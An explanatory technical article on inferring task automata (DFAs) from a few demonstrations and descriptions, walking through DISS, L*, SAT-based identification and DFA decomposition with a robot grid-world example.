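# Learning task automata from a few demonstrations and a description, and how far to trust them

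## What it means to learn a task as an automaton

A task specification is a rule that determines which complete sequences of events fulfil a task. For a robot that has to recharge its battery without driving through lava, the events might be the types of floor tile it crosses, and the specification determines which sequences of tiles count as success. Many such rules can be written as a deterministic finite automaton (DFA), which has a finite set of states, including a start state, and exactly one next state for each pair of state and event. Beginning at the start state, the automaton changes state according to each event in the sequence. It accepts the sequence if it finishes in one of a chosen set of accepting states, and rejects it otherwise.

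Writing such automata by hand is hard even for specialists, and many working systems have no written specification. Researchers have therefore tried to infer the automaton from things people can easily supply: a recording or two of someone doing the task, a few sentences describing it, or both. This work combines two older fields. Grammatical inference studies how to recover a formal language from samples of it, and inverse reinforcement learning infers an agent's goal from its behaviour.

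### A robot, four kinds of tile, four states

*Demonstration Informed Specification Search* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Shah and colleagues, 2021) uses a small example that recurs in this literature, in which a robot moves on an eight-by-eight grid. The robot can try to move up, down, left or right, but with probability 1/32 the wind pushes it down regardless of the move it tries. Each tile is blank or contains lava, water, a recharging station or a drying station. The robot must recharge, must never touch lava, and must dry off before recharging if it has got wet.

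Four states are enough for a first version. The start state is "dry", and "recharged" is the only accepting state.

| State | lava | recharge | water | drying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dry (start) | failed | recharged | wet | dry |
| wet | failed | failed | wet | dry |
| recharged (accepting) | failed | recharged | open | recharged |
| failed | failed | failed | failed | failed |

On the sequence (water, drying, recharge), the automaton starts in dry, moves to wet, returns to dry, and ends in recharged, so it accepts. On (water, recharge), it moves to wet and then to failed, which has no way out, so it rejects that sequence and every extension of it. It also rejects (water, drying), which ends in dry, although nothing has gone wrong yet and one more step onto a recharging station would make the sequence a success.

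One cell remains open because the published versions of the task point to different answers about what happens when a robot that has already recharged drives into water. The rule in the 2021 paper is that visits to water and to recharge "must be separated by a visit to" drying. Read in both directions, this makes water straight after recharging a failure. In an earlier version of the same paper, Vazquez-Chanlatte, Shah and colleagues drew the automaton with two edges labelled "water". One has to lead from dry to wet. The drawing omits edges from a state to itself, so the other probably leads from the recharged state to either wet or failed. In *L∗LM*, Vazquez-Chanlatte, Elmaaroufi and colleagues (2025) restated the task in English, and their third rule requires only that the robot dry off before it recharges. A language model that had this rule in its prompt labelled (recharge, water) a success.

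So the cell has three plausible fillings, and short sequences can distinguish them. If the robot stays recharged, then (recharge, water) and (recharge, water, drying, recharge) both succeed. If it goes back to wet, only the longer sequence succeeds. If it fails, neither sequence succeeds. The description "recharge, avoid lava, dry off first if you get wet" doesn't determine which filling is correct.

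### Paths, demonstrations and labels

The four tile names form the alphabet, the finite set of symbols an observer uses to record behaviour. The robot's world contains more than these symbols capture, and researchers usually model it as a Markov decision process. This consists of a set of states (here, positions on the grid), a starting state, the actions available in each state, and the probability of each next state given the current state and action. A path is an alternating sequence of states and actions, such as "at this tile, tried to go left, landed one tile down".

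A labelling turns the path into a sequence of symbols the automaton can read. In the grid-world experiments, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues recorded each tile's symbol, dropped the blanks and merged repeats, so three water tiles in a row became a single "water". Merging repeats biases the learner against automata that count. The learner also can't learn a rule about anything the alphabet leaves out, such as a speed limit when no symbol records speed, however much data it has.

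A demonstration is a path that an expert generates while trying to fulfil the task. It isn't labelled as a success or failure, and the expert may have failed or may not have finished. In one of the two demonstrations on the 8×8 grid, the robot tries to move left, slips into the water, goes to a drying tile and then heads downward, where the recording stops. The automaton rejects the resulting sequence, (water, drying), even though the expert was pursuing this task. A labelled example, by contrast, is a complete sequence together with a statement of whether it fulfils the task. It implies nothing about wind, distances or intentions.

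Treating demonstrations as positive examples would therefore be a mistake, and it would also discard information. The detour to the drying tile is informative because the expert could have taken a shorter way to the charger and did not. To use that information, a learner needs a model of how experts choose their moves. It can then compute how improbable the recorded path would be under a given candidate task (the path's "surprise").

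### Why an automaton and not a reward

Researchers usually represent a goal as a reward function, which assigns a number to each state of the world. An agent then acts to maximise the expected total reward. Inverse reinforcement learning traditionally infers the reward function from demonstrations.

Vazquez-Chanlatte (2022), in *Specifications from Demonstrations*, gives a small grid world in which this goes wrong. Recharge tiles carry positive rewards and lava carries negative ones, and on the original map the best policy recharges and avoids the lava. When one recharging station is removed and the rewards stay the same, the best policy cuts through the lava to reach another station. The episode ends at each step with probability 0.69, so every extra step cuts the chance of arriving to less than a third, and a long detour can reduce the expected reward more than crossing the lava does. Whether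 these rewards lead to avoiding lava therefore depends on the map. An automaton for the task classifies the sequence (lava, recharge) as a failure on every map, although removing a station can still make the task harder or even impossible.

A reward that depends only on the current tile also lacks memory, so it gives the same value to a wet robot at the charger as to a dry one. A designer can fix this by adding "is it wet?" to the description of the state, but must know beforehand that wetness matters. The states of a DFA provide this memory, so a learner that finds the right states has found what the task requires the robot to keep track of. Two histories need separate states exactly when some continuation leads one of them to success and the other to failure. For example, the empty history and (water) need separate states because "recharge" completes the task after the first and ruins it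 after the second.

Two automata can also be combined exactly, by running them side by side, treating each pair of states as one state, and accepting when both accept. Reward functions are harder to combine because they have no "common currency", as Ho, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues put it in *Learning and Teaching Task Specifications from Demonstrations*. Adding a reward for staying dry to a reward for charging requires weighting one against the other, and a bad weighting achieves one at the expense of the other.

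In the robot's task, "recharge and avoid lava" needs three states (searching, recharged, failed), and "never recharge while wet" needs three more (dry, wet, failed). Combining the two gives nine pairs of states. All the pairs that contain a failure behave alike, which leaves five states, one more than in the table above: dry, wet, recharged and dry, recharged and wet, and failed. In the combined automaton, a robot that recharges and then gets wet has still succeeded, but it fails if it recharges again before drying off. No entry in the open cell can express this, so "dry off before recharging" has a fourth reading, which a strict reader might well prefer.

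The contrast with rewards is not absolute. One can always add the automaton's state to the state of the world and give a reward for finishing in an accepting state, and Vazquez-Chanlatte describes specifications as a class of sparse, memory-augmented rewards. A DFA also treats all successes as equal, so a path that runs beside the lava counts as much as a safe one, and any preference for the safe path has to come from the chance of slipping in the dynamics. Using an automaton doesn't prevent someone from specifying the wrong task, which the thesis calls "still possible - if not inevitable", but the mistake stays fixed in the automaton, where someone can see it in a diagram.

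### How little a handful of examples determines

An automaton is consistent with a set of labelled examples if it accepts all the positive ones and rejects all the negative ones. The identification problem is to find the smallest consistent DFA, or the few smallest. If no sequence has both labels, a consistent DFA always exists, because an algorithm can give every prefix in the data its own state. An automaton can accept or reject sequences longer than any in the data and still be consistent, so infinitely many automata fit any finite set of examples. Many of them can be very small. For three positive and three negative examples over a three-letter alphabet, Vazquez-Chanlatte counts 12 consistent DFAs with two states and 2,243 with three.

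The examples for the robot's task don't determine it either. In an appendix, the 2025 paper by Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues lists nine labelled examples. The positive ones are (recharge) and (water, drying, recharge). The negative ones are (water), (water, drying), (water, recharge), (water, lava, recharge), (water, lava, drying, recharge), (water, lava, water, lava) and (lava, recharge, drying). Traced through the four-state table, they use ten of its sixteen cells. The six unused cells are the four in the "recharged" row, because no example continues after a successful recharge, and those for drying while dry and water while wet. Each of these six cells could hold any of the four states without changing how any example is labelled, so 4⁶ = 4,096 different tasks agree with all nine examples.

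Assuming that repeating a symbol never makes a difference, as the merging of repeats implies, rules out far more automata than another example would. It fixes three of the six free cells. The "recharged" row then has two choices left for lava, three for water and three for drying, which leaves 18 automata. In half of these, a recharged robot may drive through lava without penalty.

Choosing the smallest automaton consistent with these nine examples would give a badly wrong result, because three states are enough to fit them. From the start state, recharge leads to the accepting state, and water or lava leads to a middle state. From the middle state, drying leads back to the start and lava leads to the accepting state. From the accepting state, water leads to the start, and drying or recharge leads to the middle state. All other events leave the state unchanged. This automaton labels all nine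 examples correctly, but it also accepts (water, lava). The assumption about repeats happens to exclude it, because a second recharge would undo the first, but the labels don't.

Finding the smallest consistent automaton is also NP-hard, as E. Mark Gold proved in 1978, so no known algorithm solves every instance in time polynomial in the size of the data. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can even guarantee an automaton within a polynomial factor of the minimum size.

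Small instances are still manageable. The usual approach starts from the tree of all prefixes of the examples and gives each prefix a colour that stands for a state. Two prefixes may share a colour only if they do not have opposite labels and, whenever the same symbol extends both, the resulting prefixes also share a colour. The empty sequence can share a colour with (water, drying) but not with (water), because adding "recharge" to the empty sequence and to (water) gives one positive and one negative example.

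A program translates these conditions into a logical formula that is satisfiable exactly when a consistent DFA with a given number of states exists. It then passes the formula to a SAT solver, a general-purpose search program for such formulas. The procedure Vazquez-Chanlatte describes raises the number of states until the formula becomes satisfiable, then uses binary search to find the smallest number of edges between different states. To list further candidates, it adds a clause that forbids the solution just found and runs the solver again. In practice, this produces a ranked list of small automata, and the learning systems built on the procedure use the solver as a black box.

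Gold's other result, from 1967, is that no learner can identify every regular language (the languages that DFAs recognise) from positive examples alone, even if the examples never stop and the learner may revise its guess as often as it likes. A learner that succeeds on every finite language must eventually guess that (recharge) is the only success if it sees nothing else. Then (water, drying, recharge) arrives and repeats until the learner settles on those two sequences, then a third arrives, and so on through an infinite language. The learner changes its guess infinitely often, so it never converges on that language.

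An expert's recordings are, at best, positive examples, so this seems to rule out learning from demonstrations. Vazquez-Chanlatte's thesis avoids the problem by giving up the guarantee that the learner will exactly identify every possible language. The learner instead returns degrees of belief over automata, in the hope that they concentrate on the right one.

A rough count shows how much information those beliefs must supply. With four states and four symbols, a transition table has 16 cells with four options each, which gives 4¹⁶ = 2³² tables. Each state may or may not be accepting, which adds a factor of 2⁴ and brings the total to at most 2³⁶, or about 69 billion, automata. Some of these differ only in the names of the three states other than the start, but removing those duplicates reduces the count by a factor of at most six, or less than three bits. A yes/no label carries at most one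 bit on average, so if every automaton is equally likely at the outset, nine labels supply at most nine of the roughly 36 bits needed to single one out.

The possible automata cannot all be equally likely when the number of states has no upper limit, because no uniform distribution exists over an infinite list. Every learner in this field has to favour some automata before it sees any data. The common choice is to favour short descriptions, using a single score called energy that combines the length of the description with how surprising the demonstrations are under it. A demonstration can contribute more than one bit, since each move is evidence, but only through the assumed model of the expert. When a method recovers a task from one or two recordings, most of the information has come from assumptions like these, so the result is only as good as those assumptions.

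### Learning by asking

A learner can do much better if it chooses its own questions. In Dana Angluin's L∗ algorithm (1987), the learner asks a teacher two types of question. A membership query asks whether a given sequence fulfils the task. An equivalence query presents a complete automaton and asks whether it is exactly right. The teacher either confirms it or returns a counterexample, a sequence that the automaton labels wrongly.

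The learner records the teacher's answers in an observation table. *A Verified Implementation of the L∗-Algorithm in Lean* (Mascherbauer and Aichernig, 2026) gives an example over the alphabet {a, b}, with ε for the empty sequence. Each cell holds the answer (1 for yes) for the row's sequence followed by the column's sequence.

| Sequence | then ε | then a |
|---|---|---|
| ε | 1 | 0 |
| a | 0 | 1 |
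| b | 0 | 1 |
| aa | 1 | 0 |
| ab | 0 | 1 |

The top two rows, ε and a, stand for states. The three below them extend those sequences by one symbol and determine the transitions. Two sequences with different rows must belong to different states, because some continuation separates them. Here ε has the row (1, 0) and a has (0, 1), so there are at least two states. Every lower row matches one of the upper ones, a property called closedness. If one did not, the learner would move that sequence up as a new state. The learner must also check consistency, which means that sequences with the same row still match when the same symbol extends both. The two upper rows differ, so this condition holds trivially. The learner can then read the automaton off the table. The start state is accepting, and both a and b lead from it to the second state. From the second state, a leads back to the start and b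 leads to the second state again. Filling the ten cells takes eight membership queries, since two of the sequences occur twice.

If the teacher answers the equivalence query with a counterexample, the automaton has treated two different situations as one. A blog post, *L∗ Search and Inference of Deterministic Finite Automata*, explains a later variant by Ronald Rivest and Robert Schapire that locates the error directly. The learner replaces longer and longer beginnings of the counterexample with the stored sequence for the state that the automaton reaches at that point, and asks the teacher to label each result. The teacher's answer matches the counterexample's true label when nothing is replaced and the automaton's wrong label when everything is, so it must change somewhere in between, and binary search finds where. The part of the counterexample after that point becomes a new column in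 the table. This column separates two situations that the learner had merged, so every counterexample adds at least one state.

This keeps the number of queries low. For a task with four states, the learner meets at most three counterexamples and then a confirmation. Filling the table takes at most as many membership queries as the number of symbols times the square of the number of states, which is 64 for the robot, and each binary search adds a few more. The same amount of data gathered passively might never single out the task.

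Mascherbauer and Aichernig prove separately what each part of L∗'s guarantee requires of the teacher, and the Lean proof assistant checks their proof against the running code. If the membership answers fit some regular language and every counterexample is genuine, L∗ terminates, and its automaton is never larger than the smallest correct one. The automaton is guaranteed to be correct only if the teacher never confirms a wrong one.

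The equivalence query is the hardest for real teachers to answer. A person can often judge one sequence, and later systems pass such questions to a language model, but hardly anyone can confirm that an automaton is correct on infinitely many sequences. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues note that practical systems replace the equivalence query. Some test random sequences, which gives a result that is probably approximately correct for the distribution the sequences were drawn from. Others use candidate elimination, asking only about sequences on which the small automata that are still consistent disagree.

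For the robot, two well-chosen membership queries would determine which of the four readings of water after recharging is correct. The first is (recharge, water). If the answer is yes, the second is (recharge, water, recharge), and if it is no, the second is (recharge, water, drying, recharge). An expert who gives a recording that ends at the charger has not answered any of these queries.

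## Inferring an automaton from one or two demonstrations

A program that learns a task from recordings must come up with good candidate tasks and score each one against the recordings. Researchers worked out the scoring first, using a fixed list of candidates.

### Scoring a fixed list of rules

In *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (2017), Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues imagined a robot that already had instructions to recharge and avoid lava, and had to learn from five recordings not to recharge while wet. They generated 930 candidate rules from a small grammar of temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order of events. Some were odd, such as a rule that the robot should be wet before it enters lava.

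Their score compares the expert with a robot that picks actions at random. Let q be the probability that the random robot fulfils a candidate task, and p the probability that the expert does. Many distributions over paths are consistent with a given p, and the principle of maximum entropy selects the one that adds no other assumptions about the expert. Under that distribution, each path that fulfils the task is p/q times as probable as it is for the random robot, and each path that fails is (1 − p)/(1 − q) times as probable. If the expert succeeds 90% of the time and the random robot 1% of the time, each successful path is 90 times as probable for the expert, and each failing path is about a tenth as probable.

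With n recordings, p is estimated by the fraction that fulfil the candidate. The probability of the candidate given the recordings is then approximately proportional to

exp( n · [ p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)) ] )

if p is at least q, and is zero otherwise. The expression in square brackets is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here measures how far the expert's success rate departs from chance. The condition on p is there because a task and its exact opposite would otherwise get the same score.

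Some invented values for five recordings show how the score behaves.

| Recordings that fulfil the task | Chance rate q | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 1 (every path counts as a success) | 1 |
| 5 of 5 | 0.5 | 32 |
| 5 of 5 | 0.01 | 10,000,000,000 |
| 4 of 5 | 0.01 | about 8,300,000 |

If a task has q = 0.5, five random paths would all fulfil it once in 32 tries, so five successes are weak evidence that the expert was pursuing it. If q = 0.01, they would all fulfil it only once in ten billion tries. Even if one of the five recordings fails this harder task, it still scores about 260,000 times as high as the q = 0.5 task that all five fulfil.

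Computing q is the slowest step, taking 0.4 seconds per candidate on average. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues saved time by ordering the rules by strictness. If the same recordings fulfil two rules and one is stricter, the stricter rule has a q at least as low and therefore scores at least as high, so the program can skip the looser one. The program computed q for 172 of the 930 candidates, took about 95 seconds, and returned exactly the intended rule, that after touching water the robot must visit a drying tile before it recharges. The researchers also used inverse reinforcement learning to infer a single reward for the whole task. With that reward, a short-sighted agent had no incentive to head for the charger, and a far-sighted one drove through the lava.

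Vazquez-Chanlatte notes in the thesis that preferring strict tasks can lead to overfitting. The strictest task that fits the data accepts only the recorded paths, and it would rank above every other rule on the list if the list contained it. The grammar used in the 2017 experiment excluded this task from the list.

A fixed list also doesn't work for automata. There are at least 11 billion four-state automata over the robot's alphabet, not counting copies that differ only in state names. Scoring them one by one at 0.4 seconds each would take about 145 years. A designer could shorten the list, but only by deciding beforehand what the robot has to remember, which is part of what the program is supposed to infer.

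### Predicting what an expert would do

Another flaw in the 2017 score is that it boosts all successful paths by the same factor, including those that succeeded only because of the wind, as though the expert could influence the wind. In *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (2019), Vazquez-Chanlatte and Sanjit Seshia switched to maximum *causal* entropy, under which an expert's choices can depend on the past but not on events that haven't happened yet. They left open how to alter a task systematically to make the recordings more likely. Demonstration Informed Specification Search (DISS), the 2021 method that the robot's 8×8 grid comes from, provides a way to do this, so it can search without a list.

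To evaluate a candidate, DISS first computes how an expert with that task would behave. Each path gets a value V, and each action a available at the end of the path gets a value Q:

- Q(path, a) is the average of V over the states to which a may lead.
- V(path) is ln Σ exp Q(path, a), summed over the available actions, as long as the path is unfinished.
- V(path) is λ for a finished path that fulfils the task, and 0 for a finished path that doesn't.

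The model expert then chooses action a with probability exp(Q(path, a) − V(path)). These are the soft Bellman equations, which use the logarithm of a sum where ordinary planning would use the largest Q. This makes better actions more likely without making any action impossible. Q and V are functions of the path rather than just the current tile, so they can depend on whether the robot is wet.

The constant λ sets how strongly the expert prefers success. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues fixed it at 10, and got nearly identical results when they instead tuned it for each candidate to bring the expert's success rate as close as possible to 80%. Suppose the expert has one move left and four possible actions. One is certain to complete the task, another completes it with probability 31/32, and the other two fail. With λ at 10, the Q values are 10, 9.69, 0 and 0, so the expert chooses the first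 action about 58% of the time, the second 42%, and each failing action 0.003%. The expert almost never picks a failing action but only mildly prefers the certain action to the slightly risky one, so a single recorded move is weak evidence about risks of that size.

The surprise of a recording is the negative natural log of its probability under this policy. A move with probability 1/3 adds ln 3, or about 1.10, and the total surprise of several recordings is the sum of their individual surprises. The wind adds the same amount under every candidate task, so it doesn't affect the comparison.

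This requires planning for each candidate separately. Four actions over a horizon of 15 steps give more than a billion action sequences, even without accounting for the wind. The planner from the 2019 paper avoids listing them by storing the possibilities in a binary decision diagram, a data structure that merges identical parts.

### Which untaken path to relabel

An automaton is discrete, so the surprise can't be differentiated with respect to it and minimized by gradient descent. DISS works around this by using what the expert could have done instead.

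DISS arranges the recordings in a prefix tree, where recordings share nodes until they differ. A path that isn't in the recordings matches them up to some last node, called its pivot. At each node, DISS combines the values of all the ways to leave the recordings there into one number, the pivot value. At nodes where the expert chooses an action, the pivot value is the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of Q over the untaken actions. At nodes where the environment responds, it is the average of V over the outcomes that aren't in the recordings.

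In a small example from Vazquez-Chanlatte, an expert takes one of three actions available at a node, each with a Q of 1. The pivot value of the other two actions is ln(2e) = 1 + ln 2, or about 1.69. The value of the whole node is 1 + ln 3, so the expert's action has probability 1/3 and a surprise of 1.10. If a change to the task lowered the pivot value from 1.69 to 0, the probability of the expert's action would rise to 73% and its surprise would fall to 0.31.

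The pivot values are all one needs to compute the surprise of the recordings, and they are ordinary numbers, so the surprise has a derivative with respect to each of them. For the pivot value at node k, the derivative is

Σ count(i→j) · [ P(i, k) − P(j, k) ]

where the sum runs over the expert's recorded moves from a node i to a node j, and count(i→j) is the number of recordings that contain the move. P(x, k) is the probability that a path starting at node x follows the recordings as far as k and leaves them there. Each bracket therefore measures how much a recorded move reduced the chance of leaving at k. In the example with three actions, the chance of leaving was 2/3 before the move and zero after it, so that move contributes 2/3.

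A positive derivative means that the departures at k are too attractive under the candidate task, since the expert did not take them. DISS then takes a departing path that the candidate accepts and labels it negative, because removing a successful path that leaves at k from the task lowers the pivot value. A negative derivative usually means that the value of where the expert was heading is too low under the candidate. In that case DISS takes a departing path that the candidate rejects and labels it positive, because adding such a path to the task raises the pivot value.

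The program picks the node at random, favouring large derivatives, and then draws the path from the candidate's own policy, because relabelling a path that the model expert would hardly ever take changes little. (The formula for picking the node in the 2021 paper has a minus sign that would favour small derivatives. The thesis prints it without the sign, which fits the description in both.)

### One round on the grid

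We can follow one round using only the unfinished recording, which includes a detour from the water to a drying tile. Suppose the current candidate is "recharge and avoid lava".

1. The planner computes the policy for this candidate over 15 steps. From the water, a short path leads straight to a charger, and the policy gives it a substantial probability because the candidate accepts it.
2. The expert went to the drying tile instead. At the node where that happened the derivative is positive, and it is larger than at any other node.
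3. The program draws a path that leaves the recording there and fulfils the candidate task. The direct path to the charger qualifies, and its sequence of events is (water, recharge).
4. The program reverses the label, so (water, recharge) becomes a negative example.
5. A SAT-based identification program lists the first 20 automata, in order of size, that are consistent with all the labels so far. DISS draws the next candidate from these, favouring small ones.

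The new label is an unconfirmed guess that would make the expert's detour easier to explain, and it leaves several possibilities open. For instance, an automaton that treats water as fatal also rejects (water, recharge). But under that automaton, nothing the robot does after the slip can succeed, so the policy moves at random from then on, and each recorded move adds ln 4, or about 1.39, to the surprise.

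The next rounds can correct this. The derivative at the end of a single unfinished recording is never positive, because none of the expert's moves made the path less likely to get that far. If the program picks that node, it therefore looks for a continuation that the candidate rejects and labels that continuation positive. One such continuation produces (water, drying, recharge). With (recharge) as another positive example, and the prior knowledge that the task requires recharging and forbids lava, the automaton needs at least four states to distinguish the robot's situations at the start, after water, after recharging and after lava.

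### When two actions do the same thing

The derivative is reliable only if no two actions available at a recorded state are interchangeable, an assumption that Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues take from the Luce choice axiom. In the top-left corner of a grid, for example, "up" and "left" might both leave the robot where it is. If the expert chose "left", a path that starts with "up" and then continues identically counts as a departure from the demonstration, although it passes through the same tiles. DISS may then label that path negative to explain why the expert didn't take it, which also marks the expert's successful tile sequence as a failure. A later round can undo the mistake, but Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues warn that such conflicts can seriously degrade performance.

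Their repair starts from the opposite assumption, that all actions and outcomes at each point of the recording are interchangeable. The prefix tree is then a single chain that no path can leave. When a candidate task gives two actions different values, the program splits them in the tree. This version requires knowing which states and actions are reachable from each state. Sampling actions and testing them as they turn up removes that requirement, but then some of the pivot values may still depend on each other.

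### Searching by energy

Since the labels are guesses, simply piling them up could lock in an early mistake. DISS therefore treats the search as simulated annealing, a method that usually moves to better solutions but sometimes accepts a worse one in order to escape a dead end. The quantity to minimise is the energy,

energy = size + θ · surprise

where size is the length of a binary description of the automaton. Most of that description consists of the transitions between different states. The weight θ was 1 in the 2021 experiments. The method takes the probability of a task to be proportional to exp(−energy), so a task whose energy is lower by 3 is about 20 times as probable.

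In an invented example, automaton A has size 20 and surprise 14, and automaton B has size 26 and surprise 5. With θ = 1, their energies are 34 and 31, so B is about 20 times as probable, because its extra rule reduces surprise by more than the six units it adds to the description. With θ = 1/2, the energies are 27 and 28.5, so A is more probable. The order changes at θ = 2/3, and the recordings can't determine what θ should be.

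In the thesis, Vazquez-Chanlatte moved the weight to size, setting it to θ = 1/50, and gave surprise a weight of 1. The same two automata then have energies of 14.4 and 5.52, which makes B about 7,000 times as probable. The choice of 50 reflects an expectation that the task won't need a description much longer than that (the true automaton needs about 40). This preference for simple tasks is much weaker than the one in the 2021 paper, although the appeal to Occam's razor is worded the same in both.

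In each round, DISS keeps a new candidate if it has lower energy. If the energy is higher by d, DISS keeps the candidate with probability exp(−d/T), where the temperature T falls from 101 to 1 over a hundred rounds. It therefore keeps a candidate that is worse by 10 about nine times in ten at the start and almost never at the end. Every ten rounds, it returns to the examples behind one of the best candidates so far. The thesis version does this every 30 rounds and also drops examples with probability 1/20 in each round, so the labels that remain are mostly ones it keeps rediscovering.

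### The experiment

Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues tested DISS on the 8×8 grid with the 15-step horizon. In the "monolithic" variant, DISS received two complete, unlabeled recordings. In one, the agent went straight to a charger, and in the other it slipped into water, dried off and then recharged. DISS had to find the whole task among all automata over the four tile symbols. In the "incremental" variant, it received only the unfinished recording, along with the information that the task required recharging and avoiding lava.

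One baseline enumerated consistent automata in order of size, optionally considering only those that accept the recordings. The other was DISS with the pivots picked uniformly at random. This second baseline is fairly strong, since it still used the sign of the derivative to decide how to relabel a path.

DISS found low-energy automata in fewer rounds than either baseline. In the incremental variant, it needed fewer than six rounds. In the monolithic variant, the energy dropped sharply around round 15, when DISS found that lava leads to permanent failure. Vazquez-Chanlatte reran the experiment for the thesis and took the median of five runs. With a strong preference for large derivatives, DISS needed 10 to 30 rounds in the monolithic variant and typically one or two in the incremental variant, compared with 13 for enumeration.

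The running times from 2021 show a smaller advantage.

| Variant | DISS | Random pivots | Enumeration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monolithic | 542 s | 764 s | 617 s |
| Incremental | 353 s | 464 s | 820 s |

In the monolithic variant, DISS is only 12% faster than enumeration. The authors argue that even these times make DISS look faster than it is, because it often revisits automata it has already planned for, while the baselines keep encountering new ones. Planning took up most of the running time for all three methods, at around 4 to 10 seconds per automaton in the thesis.

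The program also had help that isn't visible in the recordings. The authors dropped blank tiles and merged repeats, which they found necessary to get the random-pivot baseline to work. In the thesis, the program also forbids any symbol that occurs only in negative examples, which is exactly the form of the lava rule. The thesis therefore reports faster discovery of the task partly because the sampler was already biased toward rules of this kind.

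The choice of recordings also matters. At each step the wind blows with probability 1/32, and without the slip neither recording would contain a wet robot. An expert who always took the dry route to the charger would provide almost no evidence about drying off. So DISS can find the rule from one or two recordings when one of them happens to contain a relevant accident. The experiment doesn't show how often that happens, for this task or any other.

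DISS did less well in a later rerun, when Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues used the plain version as the baseline for *L∗LM*, their version with a language model. No plain run reached an energy as low as the true automaton's before the rounds ran out, so the search missed a lower-energy answer each time.

### What the recordings leave open

Searching longer would not have fixed the errors in the original experiment. The best automata from both variants contained the rule that a wet robot must dry off before recharging. They differed from the true automaton mainly in which sequences they accepted after the robot visited one kind of tile. This was most likely the recharging station, where both complete recordings end. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues explain that in this grid, with this horizon, the leftmost tile of that kind is effectively a dead end. Different rules for what follows it therefore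 lead to nearly the same behaviour, and many of the competing automata had exactly the same energy.

The difference still matters because, as Lauffer, Yalcinkaya and colleagues (2022) point out in *Learning Deterministic Finite Automata Decompositions from Examples and Demonstrations*, the learned automaton permits a visit that the task rules out. An agent that followed it in a larger grid, or for longer than 15 steps, could break the rule, and the original recordings would contain no sign of this risk. Lauffer and colleagues recovered the task exactly by representing it as several smaller automata.

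This problem arises whenever two tasks lead the expert to choose actions with the same probabilities everywhere in an environment. Every possible recording from that environment is then equally surprising under both tasks, so only their sizes can separate them. More recordings from the same environment would not help distinguish them. The simplest case is a grid without lava, where no recording can show that the expert would have avoided lava.

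Recordings from elsewhere might help distinguish the four readings of what happens when a recharged robot drives into water. The readings differ only after the robot has recharged, so a useful recording would have to continue past that point, at a station beside water. The model expert would avoid the water if it undid the success and enter it freely if it made no difference. Someone has to suspect the ambiguity before they can arrange such a recording.

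Even complete knowledge of the expert's behaviour leaves some of this ambiguity. Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2025), in *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies*, studied reward machines, automata that give a numerical reward at each transition instead of accepting or rejecting at the end. They assume the learner knows the probability of each expert action after every possible sequence of events up to a certain length. They call two machines policy-equivalent if they produce the same probabilities, and prove that a finite length is always enough to recover the true machine up to policy equivalence. That length depends on the number of states in the environment and an upper bound on the number in the machine. The learner can't distinguish between policy-equivalent machines by observing the expert's policy.

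### Planning for every candidate

Planning took so much computation that DISS was limited to small grids, and the 2021 paper ends by calling for faster planners that don't need a model of the environment. DISS's immediate successors kept this planning step. Lauffer and colleagues used fewer than 60 labelled examples and found that conjecturing them still took most of the time, rather than identifying automata. *L∗LM* also runs DISS as a black box and so computes a policy for each candidate.

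Shehab and colleagues search for the machine's structure without planning. If the expert acts differently on the same tile after two different histories, those histories must lead to different states of the machine. For example, if the expert leaves a tile for the charger when dry but for the drying station after touching water, the machine must record whether the expert has touched water. The program collects all such pairs of histories and passes them to a SAT solver, which finds the smallest machine that puts the two histories in each pair in different states. Once the structure is known, a separate inverse reinforcement learning step infers the rewards.

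This approach needs more data than one or two recordings provide. They contain only one action for most nodes, which isn't enough to estimate a probability, let alone compare two. The authors note that a finite number of recordings can approximate the policy as closely as desired, but they leave open how many it takes. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (2026) extends the approach to cases where the labelling isn't supplied, so the program has to learn which tiles count as "water" along with the machine. It also starts from knowledge of the expert's policy, so it doesn't replace the planner for someone who has only one recording.

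DISS could use a planner that requires less computation without changing the rest of the method, because it needs only the probabilities of the moves along the recordings and sampled continuations. According to the thesis, the environment could even be continuous. A single trained policy that takes the candidate automaton as an input could in principle provide both the probabilities and the continuations, provided that its choices are close to those of the maximum-entropy expert.

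## Narrowing the candidates by assuming structure

When several automata explain the recordings equally well, DISS chooses between them by size, which depends on the notation. A designer who expects the task to have a certain form can choose a notation that gives tasks of that form short descriptions, or exclude all other tasks. Either choice reduces the data a learner needs, but biases it toward the wrong automaton when the task doesn't have the expected form.

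### One task as several small automata

People tend to describe the robot's task as a list of rules, and Lauffer and colleagues learn it in that form. Their method finds several small DFAs at once, and a sequence fulfils the task only if all of them accept it. On the 8×8 grid, they recovered three rules, shown in the table below. Events missing from the table leave the state unchanged.

| Rule | Start state | Changes of state | Accepting states |
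|---|---|---|---|
| Recharge | not yet | recharge leads to done | done |
| Avoid lava | safe | lava leads to failed | safe |
| Dry off first | dry | water leads from dry to wet; from wet, drying leads to dry and recharge to failed | dry, wet |

All three automata accept (water, drying, recharge). Only "dry off first" rejects (water, recharge), and only "recharge" rejects (water, drying), so a reader can see which rule a sequence breaks. A single automaton doesn't show this and can be much larger. Lauffer and colleagues needed nine states in a single DFA for a task made of two independent ordering rules.

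The search for the automata extends the colouring method for single DFAs by giving each prefix of an example one colour per automaton. The SAT solver chooses these colours, along with each automaton's accepting colours and transitions. A positive example must end on an accepting colour in every automaton, but a negative example must end on a rejecting colour in at least one. Two examples with opposite labels can therefore end on the same colour in one automaton, as long as another automaton rejects the negative example.

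*Learning DFA Decompositions from Examples and Demonstrations*, a set of slides by Lauffer, Yalcinkaya and colleagues, includes a small example over the alphabet {a, b}. The sequence (a) is positive, and the empty sequence, (b), (b, a), (a, b) and (a, a, b) are negative. Two automata with two states each are enough, one requiring an a and the other forbidding b. In the automaton that forbids b, the empty sequence and (a) share a colour despite their opposite labels, because the other automaton rejects the empty sequence.

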